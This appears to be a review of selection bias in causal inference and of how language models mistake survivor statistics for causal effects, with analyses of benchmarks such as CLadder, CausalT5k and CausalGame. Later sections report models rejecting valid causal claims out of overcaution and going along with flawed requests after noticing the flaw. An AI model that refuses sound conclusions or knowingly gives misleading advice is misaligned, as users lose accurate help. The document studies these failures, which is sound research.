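The effect of selecting on something that affects the outcome but not the exposure is harder to judge. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) simulates an experiment with a pneumonia drug. Half of all patients are severely ill, but the researchers recruit 70% of the severe cases and only 30% of the mild ones, so 70% of the participants are severely ill. If the drug raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points for severe cases and 10 for mild ones, the trial will show an average benefit of 24 points, while the benefit across all patients is 20.

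This trial contains no collider between drug and recovery, because the drug is assigned at random. Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Generalized Simple Graphical Rules for Assessing Selection Bias*, distinguish between bias caused by selecting on a collider and bias that arises because the treatment works differently in the selected group. Selecting on a collider can make a drug that does nothing for anyone seem to work, but recruiting too many severe cases can't. As *Invited Commentary* (2017) explains, selecting on a factor unrelated to the exposure can bias the result when the exposure does have an effect.

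The 24 points are also how much the drug helped the people in the trial. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) gives rules for both the effect in the general population and the effect in the selected sample. A critic who calls a trial biased because its participants are unusual should therefore say who the conclusion is supposed to cover.

This explains an apparent disagreement about randomised trials. Bareinboim and Pearl write that experiments cannot remove selection bias, whereas Hernán and colleagues hold that volunteer bias cannot occur if people are randomised after they agree to take part. Bareinboim and Pearl are concerned with the whole population, which may respond differently from the volunteers. Hernán and colleagues are asking whether selection creates a false association between treatment and outcome, which can happen when people drop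 out after randomisation but not when they volunteer before it.

### When the population figure is recoverable

A figure is recoverable if the selected data and the causal diagram together determine its value in the whole population. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, without outside data or further assumptions, P(Y | X) is recoverable if and only if S and Y are independent given X. This means that among people with the same exposure, being in the sample must be unrelated to the outcome.

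Selection by exposure passes the test, so the risks in that sample can be used as they are, but selection by outcome fails it. No method could recover the population's risks from the case-control data alone. The same 335 people could have come from the population described above, with a tenth of the non-cases kept, or from a population where the risks are 53% and 34% and the researchers kept everyone. The data would be identical in either case. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

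Outside information can sometimes settle the matter. Suppose a set of variables Z accounts for both the confounding and the link between selection and the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the effect of an intervention is then:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z, S=1) P(Z), summing over the values of Z.

This is the adjustment formula for the 1,000 firms, except that the survival rates now come from selected firms. P(Z) must still describe all firms. For example, a business database might list every well-funded firm but only half of the poorly funded ones. Survival is still 30% for well-funded firms and 5% for poorly funded ones, whatever their strategy. But 39% of the firms in the database are well funded, compared with 24% of all firms. Using the database's share would give a survival rate of 15%, while using the true share, which might come from an official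 register, gives the correct 11%.

The formula works here because funding is the only confounder and alone determines which firms the database lists. If the database also deleted firms when they closed, survival would affect S directly, and adjusting for funding wouldn't be enough. A list of only survivors is worse, because it includes no firms that closed. Combining it with the fact that 90% of all firms are bold would show that bold firms survive half as often as cautious ones, but not how often either kind survives.

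Correa, Tian and Bareinboim extend this approach to give complete conditions under which adjustment, using outside data such as a census, can correct for both confounding and selection. But someone who leaves an arrow into S out of the diagram may wrongly conclude from the algebra that a quantity is recoverable.

The test also applies to the text from which language models learn. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, points out that a person's year of birth doesn't predict their gender in general but does among people with Wikipedia pages, because access to recognition has changed over time. BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, had learned this association. When McMilin gave them sentences that revealed only a person's stage of life and a date, the pronouns they predicted varied with the year. McMilin argues that the unbiased relation can't be recovered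 from such text without more data or assumptions. The experiment tested what models had absorbed from a selected corpus, not how they interpret a selection condition in a question, so it is only related evidence.

### Weighting the selected cases

Inverse-probability weighting makes each selected person stand in for similar people who were not selected. Hernán and colleagues give the example of four untreated women of similar age and health, three of whom drop out of a study. The one who remains had a 1 in 4 chance of staying, so she gets a weight of 4.

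Zhang and Lu use the method in a simulated trial of a drug to prevent malaria. The drug does nothing, and 40% of people in both groups catch malaria. But both the drug and malaria can cause fever, and people with a fever are much more likely to take the blood test that detects malaria. With 1,000 people in each group, their probabilities imply these average numbers:

| | With fever | Of these, tested | Without fever | Of these, tested |
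|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, malaria | 360 | 324 | 40 | 4 |
| Drug, no malaria | 240 | 216 | 360 | 36 |
| No drug, malaria | 240 | 216 | 160 | 16 |
| No drug, no malaria | 60 | 54 | 540 | 54 |

Among people who took the test, 57% of the drug group had malaria (328 of 580), compared with 68% of the other group (232 of 340). The useless drug seemed to prevent malaria, mainly because healthy people who didn't take it rarely had a fever and so rarely took the test. In the simulations, the share of trials that wrongly found an effect approached 100% as the sample grew.

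To correct this, a researcher weights each tested person with a fever by 1/0.9 and each tested person without one by 1/0.1. The 54 healthy people in the last row who had no fever then count as 540. The weighted numbers match the original groups, and malaria is equally common with and without the drug.

Researchers often adjust for a third variable by comparing people separately at each of its values. Doing this with fever would not remove the false benefit. Among people with a fever, 60% of the drug group have malaria, against 80% of the others. Among people without a fever, the figures are 10% and 23%. The false benefit appears in both comparisons because the drug and malaria both affect whether someone has a fever.

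Weighting requires information about people outside the sample. In this trial, the researchers must know which of the people who skipped the test had a fever. They must also have recorded everything that affects both selection and the outcome, and Hernán and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure they have. For example, if people who had recently visited a malarial area were more likely to take the test, weighting by fever alone would leave some bias.

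Everyone must also have had some chance of selection. If the list excludes every failed firm, no weighting can make the surviving firms represent the failed ones. The estimated chances must also be right. Gkatzionis and colleagues criticise the common practice of estimating them with a model that leaves out interactions between variables, because those interactions largely determine the size of the bias.

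Even correct weights may give an estimate for a population that nobody could bring about. Hernán and colleagues consider a study of Alzheimer's disease in which some participants die of other causes before developing it. Weighting the survivors would estimate how many people would develop Alzheimer's if nobody died of anything else, which is of doubtful use to someone planning care.

### Setting bounds

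Without the information needed for weighting, a researcher may still be able to estimate how large the error from selection could be. The most cautious method is to calculate the result under the most extreme assumptions about the missing data. In the malaria trial, 420 people in the drug group took no test. If none of them had malaria, the true rate in that group would be 33%, and if all of them did, it would be 75%. The range for the group without the drug is 23% to 89%. The drug could therefore have reduced malaria by as much as 56 percentage points or increased it by as much as 52. These bounds assume nothing about the untested people, but they are too wide to guide a decision.

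Narrower bounds need stronger assumptions. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding bias due to selection*, derive limits on the bias from how strongly the unmeasured factors behind it are related to the measured variables. The analyst must propose and defend values for the strength of those relationships, but doesn't have to assume that they follow a particular mathematical form.

The selection factor for odds ratios allows a similar calculation. If a researcher can argue that it lies between 2/3 and 1.5, an observed odds ratio of 2.11 implies a true one between 1.4 and 3.2, so selection of that strength could not explain the whole association. If the factor might be as large as 3, the true odds ratio could be as low as 0.7, and the exposure might even be protective.

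Bareinboim and Pearl offer another approach for studies that also have unmeasured confounders. It uses an instrument, something that affects the outcome only through the treatment, such as a lottery that encourages people to take the treatment. Researchers already use instruments to bound causal effects, but the usual calculation assumes no selection bias. Bareinboim and Pearl show that an instrument can also remove that bias if it affects selection only through the treatment and the outcome, is related to both, takes enough different values and has a known distribution in the whole population. The result is still a range for the causal effect, because the confounders remain unmeasured.

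## Why models answer the causal question with the selected statistic

Showing that bold firms survive less often than cautious ones takes only two divisions, which a current language model can do easily. If the model still advises boldness because 82% of survivors were bold, poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the mistake. Another possible explanation comes from psychologists studying human judgment, who have suggested that people who find a question hard sometimes answer an easier one instead.

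### Attribute substitution

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, called this attribute substitution. A person asked about one attribute (the target attribute) instead reports a related one that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). In an example from Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002), someone estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may judge by how easily they can think of quick breakups.

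Substitution happens only when the target attribute is hard to assess, a related attribute comes to mind easily, and the person doesn't notice the switch. Kahneman holds that people who make this mistake understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one. When they do notice, they adjust or abandon their answer.

Knowing the right method doesn't prevent the mistake. In 1969, 84 people at meetings of mathematical psychologists, some of whom had written statistics textbooks, answered questions about how far they could trust statistical results. Their guesses were poor, although Kahneman and Frederick say that most could have found the correct answers with a quick calculation. A model's ability to define survivorship bias is therefore weak evidence that the model will avoid it.

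An experiment about Tom W., a fictional graduate student, tested for substitution directly. Participants read a personality sketch of him. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had, and a third ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The third group also learned that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful validity, so they should have relied mainly on the size of each field. Instead, their rankings correlated at 0.97 with the first group's resemblance rankings. The experimenters had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, so resemblance and size correlated at −0.65.

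For the founder, the target is how much choosing a bold strategy over a cautious one would change the chance of survival, or P(survive | do(bold)) − P(survive | do(cautious)). The substitute is the share of survivors that were bold, P(bold | survive), which is 82%. The target is hard to assess because it can't be calculated from the list of survivors. The substitute is easy because it is in the prompt and concerns the same strategy and outcome. A phrase such as "the survivors, who took bold risks" might also suggest that the risks caused the survival, an inference called eliciture. It is less clear what it would mean for a model not to notice that it had answered with the substitute.

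### The inverse fallacy

Mistaking P(bold | survive) for P(survive | bold) is an example of the inverse fallacy, which is confusing the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The probability of a positive result given the disease is 100%, but the probability of the disease given a positive result is about 2%. Shavit (2026) notes in *Two base rates, two weights* that physicians make this mistake.

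Shavit also points out that getting from one probability to the other takes two corrections. For the bold firms:

P(survive | bold) = P(bold | survive) × P(survive) ÷ P(bold) = 0.82 × 0.11 ÷ 0.90 = 0.10

Multiplying by 0.11 accounts for how rare survival is, and dividing by 0.90 accounts for how common boldness is. Someone who forgot to divide would get 9% for bold firms and 2% for cautious ones. Bold firms would then seem more than four times as likely to survive as cautious ones, when they are actually half as likely.

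Experiments on human learning have found a similar error since about 1980. People judge a common cue to be more strongly associated with an outcome than a rare cue, even when both predict it equally well. Shavit interprets this as a failure to divide by how common the cue is. Other accounts can also explain the finding, and no one has yet run the experiment Shavit proposes to test this interpretation.

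Leaving the divisor out of the formula doesn't change whether a bold firm seems more likely to survive or to fail, because both probabilities are divided by P(bold). Comparing a bold firm with a cautious one can reveal the error, because their probabilities have different divisors.

*Causal Schemas in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980) argued that people reason more readily from causes to effects than from effects to causes, which may explain why they turn a conditional probability round. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether it was more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equally probable if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Many people recognised this, but most of those who didn't thought the inference from mother to daughter was more probable.

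The statistic "82% of survivors were bold" gives the rate of a possible cause among cases with a known outcome. A reader who prefers to reason from cause to effect may reverse it and take it to mean that 82% of the bold survived. If this is why the error happens, it should be less common when the trait is an obvious consequence of the outcome. For example, few people who heard that 82% of surviving firms had filed accounts this year would conclude that filing accounts had kept them in business.

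Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007), in *The Role of Causality in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, replied that people can reason well about such numbers once they have a causal model that the numbers fit. In the usual version of a breast cancer screening problem, some healthy women test positive for no stated reason. People were more likely to answer correctly when the problem said that harmless cysts caused these results.

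The founder's question could be used to test this. Two prompts could both state that 90% of surviving firms are bold, and one could add that investors push new firms towards bold strategies. The addition explains why so many survivors are bold but gives no evidence about whether boldness helps. If it made a model less likely to recommend boldness, that would suggest the model had lacked a causal explanation for the 90% figure.

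A model that avoided the inverse fallacy could still mistake the survival rates of 10% and 20% for the effects of the strategies.

### Evidence from language models

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, ran an early test for attribute substitution in models. They took simple requests that Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write programs, always got right, such as adding two numbers, and asked it to give the function a misleading name, such as "product_plus_2". Across 90 such requests, accuracy fell from 100% to less than 5%. Between 52% and 80% of the programs did what the name suggested, depending on where the name appeared.

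The researchers also asked Codex to delete only the files that imported every one of several software packages. With one or two packages, it was right 90% of the time. With three or more, it wrote code that would delete the wrong files for at least 80% of requests, often because the code checked for only the first package or for any one of them. Both conditions are easier to program than the one requested, as attribute substitution would predict. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and neither task involved a causal question.

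More recent models still make similar mistakes. When a user who wanted to wash their car asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance was short, even though the car had to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,145 requests with a similar hidden obstacle, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Each request also contained numbers that suggested a calculation. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. On average, the models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

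The 54.8% comes from requests selected because they had already made a strong model fail, and the researchers note that the test isn't meant to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. The test also measures common sense, so it bears only indirectly on how models handle a statistic about survivors. In both cases, a prominent number draws the model towards a question it can answer with that number.

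Some of the responses pointed out the obstacle and went along with the request anyway. Wu and colleagues report that the model had recognised the trap in 86.2% of GLM-5.1's failed responses and 81.8% of Kimi-K2's. These percentages leave out the cases in which the model recognised the trap and avoided it. With those included, the paper's figures imply that both models went along with about 56% of the requests where they had recognised the trap.

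Even 56% is a lot, and attribute substitution doesn't explain these cases, since it requires the model not to notice the switch. The researchers put such cases to four models again, either revealing the trap or asking about the obstacle without the rest of the request. Each model gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the models had already mentioned the obstacle once, and it doesn't show whether they would have done as well on requests where they had never mentioned it.

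The study of causal illusions, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, did ask about causes. Each of its 1,000 scenarios listed 20 to 100 patients, who had recovered equally often with and without a treatment. The models acted as a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 (not effective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective).

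| Model | Average rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The correct rating was always 0, so all three models seem to have inferred effects that weren't there. But the paper acknowledges that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would raise the ratings whatever the models inferred about the drug. The study included no treatments that worked, so it can't show how far the ratings respond to evidence. It also had no human participants for comparison, didn't ask the models to reason step by step, and tested only models that are now old.

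The ratings could still test for substitution. If a model's ratings are based on how many treated patients recovered, without comparing them with the untreated ones, they would be higher in scenarios where more people recovered, even though the treatment never made any difference.

### Other possible explanations

A model might largely ignore the statistics and answer from what it has learned about the words. Many people believe that boldness helps a business, so a model might recommend boldness regardless of how bold the survivors were.

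Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, tested how much models depend on familiar words. They used CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about association, interventions and counterfactuals. They replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with symbols such as X1 and X2, and kept the numbers and the causal structure the same. These are the average scores of five small models:

| Type of question | Original names | Symbols | Loss |
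|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | None |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 points |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 points |

Yu and Zhou argue that the symbols can't have made every question harder, because scores on association didn't fall. But those scores were already close to chance, so they had little room to fall. Another of the study's checks has the same problem. The loss disappeared on questions that had used invented words from the start, but on those questions three of the five models scored close to chance and the other two gave the same answer almost every time.

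The differences between topics are better evidence that the models relied on prior knowledge. Replacing the names lowered scores by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, but raised them by 8.8 on questions about water. Scores on questions about collider bias, which are especially relevant to selection, fell by 7.7 points. On interventions, the scores of nine larger open models fell by an average of 6.7 points. The score of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell by only 3.2, though about a fifth of its responses contained no usable answer.

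Some of the loss may have come from awkward wording. One question about drinking coffee became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" Yu and Zhou acknowledge such sentences but think the pattern across topics and question types rules them out as the main cause.

Relying on variable names can be reasonable, because answering a causal question requires some knowledge from outside the data, and the names indicate which knowledge applies. It becomes a mistake when the question specifies a causal structure and the model follows a conflicting familiar belief instead.

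Familiar names don't explain all the causal illusions. Some scenarios in that study used invented names, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", and the models rated these treatments no lower than real ones. The word "medicine" may still have suggested that the treatment worked.

The wording of the training text could also contribute. Writers often describe successful people and then draw a lesson from them, so a model may have learned that advice usually follows a statistic about survivors. The evidence for this is indirect. Jones and Steinhardt found that Codex's accuracy fell from 50% to 17% when a request reversed what they took to be the usual order of two operations, and most of the errors they examined used the usual order. For example, when the request was to add two numbers and then square the result, Codex wrote a program that squared them first and then added them.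 They also suggest that programs on the code-sharing site GitHub may match their names more often than their descriptions. Codex could therefore have followed a misleading name because names had been reliable in its training data.

A third possibility is that models learn to prefer explanations that sound helpful. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and a rater may prefer clear advice to being told that the figures can't settle the question. This would explain the responses that mentioned an obstacle and then went along with the request. For example, a model might mention survivorship bias and still recommend boldness. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that training models to follow instructions strengthens some cognitive biases. That suggests later training matters, but it doesn't show that a preference for helpful-sounding explanations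 is responsible.

### Telling the explanations apart

The founder's question can help separate these explanations if an experimenter changes how common boldness is. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 firms are bold, rather than 900. Bold firms still survive 10% of the time and cautious ones 20%, so 50 of the 150 survivors are bold, and the bold share of survivors falls from 82% to 33%. A model that substitutes this share for the causal effect should recommend boldness when 900 firms are bold and caution when 500 are, while a model that relies on a general belief about boldness should give the same advice both times.

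Other changes to the prompt would test the other explanations:

| Change | Result to look for | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the bold share of survivors but keep the survival rates the same | The advice changes with the share | Attribute substitution |
| Replace "bold" and "cautious" with invented words | The model stops making the mistake | Reliance on familiar names |
| Give the same facts in wording that rarely leads to advice | The mistake becomes less common | Patterns in the training text |
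| Say that "the figures can't settle this" is an acceptable answer | The mistake becomes less common | Preference for helpful-sounding explanations |

The last change is also a hint that the figures may be inadequate, so a better test would compare the same model before and after its developers trained it on people's preferences. If the mistake were equally common before and after, that training would be an unlikely cause. The experimenter should also test every change on questions where the evidence does support a causal claim, to check whether the model overcorrects.

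More than one explanation could be right. A model might readily answer the causal question with the share of survivors because its training text contains a lot of advice based on such figures. In that case, its advice would still change with the share.

### Whether substitution explains the mistake

Even if a model's advice changed with the share of survivors, the model might have interpreted the question differently. Kahneman considers this possibility for people. Someone estimating a basketball team's chance of winning may reasonably take the question to be about how strong the two teams are. He finds it much less plausible that educated people take "probability" to mean "similarity". A founder who asks "What makes firms like these successful?" might only want a description of successful firms. A test should use wording like "Would switching to a bold strategy make my firm more likely to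 survive?", which leaves much less room for misunderstanding.

Saying that a model used a statistic because it came readily to the model is circular if the only evidence for this is that the statistic appeared in the answer. To test the explanation, the experimenter needs to make the statistic more or less prominent and see whether the advice changes.

In a similar experiment on people, students answered two questions, one about how happy they were with life in general and one about how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost uncorrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. Students who had just thought about their love lives seem to have judged those instead of their lives as a whole.

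In a similar test for a model, a researcher would ask it what share of the surviving firms were bold, and then ask for advice. The control prompt would contain the same figures but begin with an unrelated question about the same firms, such as how many employees they had. If bad advice were more common after the question about survivors, that would be evidence that drawing attention to the share helped cause the bad advice.

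Until someone shows this for selected statistics, "attribute substitution" is better understood as a description of models' answers than as an explanation of them. The description is still useful because it predicts which wrong answer a model will give. The human theory also says that an intuitive process produces an answer and a reflective one fails to correct it. A model that writes out its reasoning has a chance to correct itself, but that doesn't show that it has two corresponding processes.

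Huang and colleagues argue that one can't tell from behaviour alone whether a bias comes from a stable feature of a model's internal computation or from sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. They therefore examined models' internal activity on prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that warned against it. A simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from that activity with an average accuracy of 97.8%. But the difference in activity might only reflect which instruction the models had received.

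Their next experiment is more informative because they intervened on the models' internal activity. Adjusting it along the directions they had found reduced the rate of biased responses by 26% to 32%. But for biases in judgment, the adjustment also lowered one model's scores on tests of other abilities, by up to 19 points. Some of the change in that model's answers, Qwen's, may therefore have come from general damage.

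The biases they studied included neglect of base rates, but not mistaking a selection condition for a cause. To test for that mistake, researchers would have to find internal activity that represents the share among survivors, alter it and see whether the model's advice changes. They would also need to check that the model could still answer other questions about the same firms.

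## Reading the results of existing tests

A score on a causal test is hard to interpret unless you know what the model was shown and which answers counted as errors. Some tests give the model a causal diagram, so it only has to calculate. Others give it a story or raw data, and it has to notice for itself that the cases have been filtered. A model that recommends boldness because most survivors were bold has either missed the filtering or failed to account for it, so the most relevant tests require the model to do both without help.

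### CLadder and Corr2Cause

CLadder, the 2023 test whose familiar names Yu and Zhou replaced with symbols, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each of which describes a causal diagram in words and gives the relevant probabilities. Yu and Zhou report that GPT-4 originally got 62% right and LLaMA-1, a weaker model, got 44%. Guessing would get about half. According to Chang and Geng, instructions for solving causal problems step by step raised GPT-4's score on association from 63% to 83%, but on interventions only from 63% to 68%. Some questions concern collider bias, but the prompt describes the diagram, so the model doesn't have to discover the collider.

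Corr2Cause (2024), by some of the same researchers, has about 400,000 items. In each, the model reads which variables are correlated and judges whether a causal claim follows. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* that Corr2Cause has no questions about selection bias.

Geng and colleagues object that tests like these measure only whether an answer was right. A low score could mean that a model overlooked a confounder, got the direction of causation wrong or rejected sound claims, and each needs a different fix.

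### Finding selection bias in data

Du and colleagues built a test, CausalPitfalls, around well-known statistical mistakes. It has 15 challenges, each with five simulated datasets of more than 500 cases. One challenge is Berkson's paradox, with examples such as two independent diseases that can each put someone in hospital.

For full marks, a model must identify hospitalisation as a collider, state the assumption that the diseases are independent, propose a valid correction such as inverse-probability weighting, and conclude that there is no real association. It gets no marks if it treats the association as real. Because the score is the share of available marks earned, it doesn't measure how often the model reached the right conclusion. A model could correctly say that the diseases are unrelated and still lose marks for not proposing a correction.

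The ten models averaged 10.8% on this challenge when they answered directly from the raw data. In a second version, each model saw the column names and the first ten rows, wrote a program to analyse the data, and interpreted the program's results. That raised the average to 17.3%. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from spring 2025, rose from 36% to 48%, and GPT-4.1 rose from 9% to 32%. Mistral 7B, a small model whose programs often failed to run, fell from 7% to 1%.

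The same models did much better on Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses once the data are split by a confounder. They averaged 31% when answering directly and 41% with code. One possible reason is that adjusting for the third variable is correct in Simpson's paradox, whereas adjusting for hospitalisation creates the bias in Berkson's. A model that adjusts for every variable it sees would do well on Simpson's paradox and badly on Berkson's. Models may also have read more about Simpson's paradox in training.

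Each challenge comes with five versions of its question, which give progressively fewer hints. The table describes the versions for Simpson's paradox, with o4-mini's average scores across all 15 challenges:

| Level | Hints in the Simpson's paradox question | Direct | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | Names the confounder, the paradox and methods of adjustment | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| Easy | Names the confounder and the paradox | 54.1% | 49.7% |
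| Medium | Tells the model to account for relevant confounders | 48.1% | 49.4% |
| Hard | Mentions potential confounders | 30.7% | 34.3% |
| Very hard | None | 17.8% | 32.8% |

These results suggest that o4-mini could often deal with a problem but didn't look for it without a hint. The gap is probably smaller than they suggest, because the easier questions also include some of what the model is graded on. For example, a model earns credit for acknowledging the confounder, which the easiest question names.

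GPT-4o marked the answers, and three doctoral students in statistics re-marked 150 of them. On the group of challenges that includes selection bias, the students' marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 8% of the marks available. This gap is small compared with the effect of the hints, but the average score for selection bias was only 10.8%, so a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

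Du and colleagues also show that models with different faults can get the same score. They gave three models data on a drink that was beneficial in one dataset and harmful in the other, and presented each dataset once with the drink named HealthPlus and once with it named UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. All three models were right in two of the four cases, though none based its answers on the data.

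### A game that shows only survivors

In CausalGame, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a model designs drones by deciding how much protection to give each of seven components. It can test designs on up to 200 drones, in at most ten batches, before submitting a final one. The score is the share of 1,000 drones built to the final design that survive. The model learns how many drones survived each trial but can inspect the damage only on the ones that came back.

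Some scenarios have a trap involving the antenna. Bad weather can destroy a drone's antenna, but a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Drones with broken antennas are therefore more likely to return, so the data given to the model includes many broken antennas. The obvious response is to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drones easier to detect.

The model goes wrong by treating damage that is common among survivors as a threat to survival. This is a different selection error from the founder's, which is to copy the survivors. Here, copying the survivors would mean having a weak antenna, which is the right design.

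Chen and colleagues also ran the game without selection bias, by giving the models a balanced sample of drones. These are average survival rates from July 2026:

| Design | Drones that survive |
|---|---|
| Starting design, unchanged | 49.0% |
| Random protection | 52.0% |
| Same high protection for every component | 52.7% |
| Random trials, then one analysis by a model | 57.5% |
| Models running their own trials, with selection bias | 63.8% |
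| Models running their own trials, without selection bias | 72.5% |
| Best possible designs | 78–85% |

Removing the selection bias raised survival by 8.7 percentage points, from 63.8%. When the models received all the data at once and submitted a design in a single turn, removing the bias raised survival by 7.2 points, from 65.4% to 72.6%. A model could reach about 50% with a simple design, without learning anything, so 63.8% was a modest improvement of about 14 points. The 8.7-point gain is more than half that size.

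This comparison is more informative than most because the researchers changed the selection and kept the game the same. But a balanced sample also contains more information about the drones that fail, so even a model that reasoned perfectly about the survivors might do better with a balanced sample. Only part of the 8.7 points may therefore come from models being misled.

The survival rate is also a poor measure of whether a model understood the problem. Each model had to explain its design in a report, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Other language models graded these reports, with only moderate agreement on causal reasoning, but the designs also suggest poor understanding. In about 10% of 504 sessions with the antenna trap, a model tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a strong one. In one of these sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 did this after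 its weak antenna had achieved 70% survival.

The 30 models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results are fairly recent. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% survival at its standard setting, 67.8% with more reasoning and 65.4% with the most.

### Stories with valid claims and traps

CausalT5k comes closest to testing whether a model will mistake a selection condition for a cause and whether it will overcorrect. Each of its 5,147 cases consists of a story of 150 to 300 words, a causal claim and the correct verdict. In some cases, the claim rests on one of eight valid designs, such as a randomised trial or a lottery. In others, it falls into one of ten traps. Four of the traps make up what Geng and colleagues call the selection family:

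| Trap | What is wrong with the evidence | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | The sample doesn't represent the population | Decline to extend the claim beyond the sample |
| Survivorship bias | Only the successes are visible | Decline to infer an effect from survivors alone |
| Healthy user bias | People chose the treatment themselves | Point out that they may also behave differently in other ways |
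| Regression to the mean | Extreme results tend to become less extreme | Avoid crediting the change to whatever someone did in between |

The founder example is a case of survivorship bias. Healthy user bias is closer to confounding, since it can arise even when the data include everyone. Geng and colleagues don't give separate scores for the selection family, so their results combine it with confounding, reverse causation and other traps. Each case is labeled with its trap and the data are public, so other researchers could calculate those scores.

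A model can't pass every part of the test just by saying that more research is necessary. On questions about interventions, a good refusal must identify the problem, ask for the information that would settle it, and decline to endorse the claim until someone supplies it. In one story, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model should ask whether anyone has compared players of similar skill or assigned the balls at random.

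To measure overcorrection, Geng and colleagues gave five models 100 of the simpler cases, half with valid claims and half with traps:

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Traps rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% | 68% |

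Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 48 of the 50 traps but accepted only 20 of the 50 valid claims. Nearly all its errors were overcorrections, so it would be misleading to read its overall score of 68% as a sign of poor causal reasoning in general. With only 50 valid claims, the 40% acceptance rate could easily be off by more than ten points. The traps also seem to have been easy, since even GPT-3.5 rejected all of them.

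### Two very different rates of rung collapse

To measure rung collapse, Geng and colleagues used 1,360 questions about interventions in which an association makes a claim tempting but the correct answer is no. Chang and Geng report the same experiment, which they ran in early 2026, in the paper where they propose a remedy called Epistemic Regret Minimization. They then tested some of the same models on 500 of CLadder's questions about interventions and found far more rung collapse:

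| Model | CausalT5k | CLadder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Not tested | 47.6% |

Chang and Geng attribute the gap to the stories in CausalT5k, which let a model use its knowledge of the world, while CLadder's questions are purely symbolic. But many of CLadder's questions are about familiar things such as smoking and vaccines, so Yu and Zhou could test the effect of removing those names.

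A simpler explanation is that the two rates measure different things. In both tests, the rate of rung collapse is the share of wrong answers. On CausalT5k, the right answer is always no, so every error at least means accepting a tempting claim. On CLadder, the right answers are half yes and half no, so errors also include rejecting true statements and getting the arithmetic wrong. A model that guessed at random would show about 50% rung collapse on CLadder, so GPT-5.4 nano's 47.6% could reflect little more than guessing.

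Chang and Geng may have made this worse by prompting the models to answer yes or no before explaining. A model that doesn't reason before it replies would have to answer CLadder's numerical questions before doing the calculation.

The low rates on CausalT5k are also hard to interpret. A model that answered no to every question would show no rung collapse, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.5% could come from good judgment, excessive caution or both. Geng and colleagues tested five models for overcorrection, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't one of them. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of AI models for driving, describes the same difficulty. The right answer to its questions about collider bias is often "no", and models that tend to answer no do well on them while failing much of the rest of the test.

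Some of the labels are debatable too. Chang and Geng estimate that up to 1% or 2% of them may be wrong, which is as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate. They also give the model's error rate as 0.9%, or 12 cases, so its exact value is uncertain.

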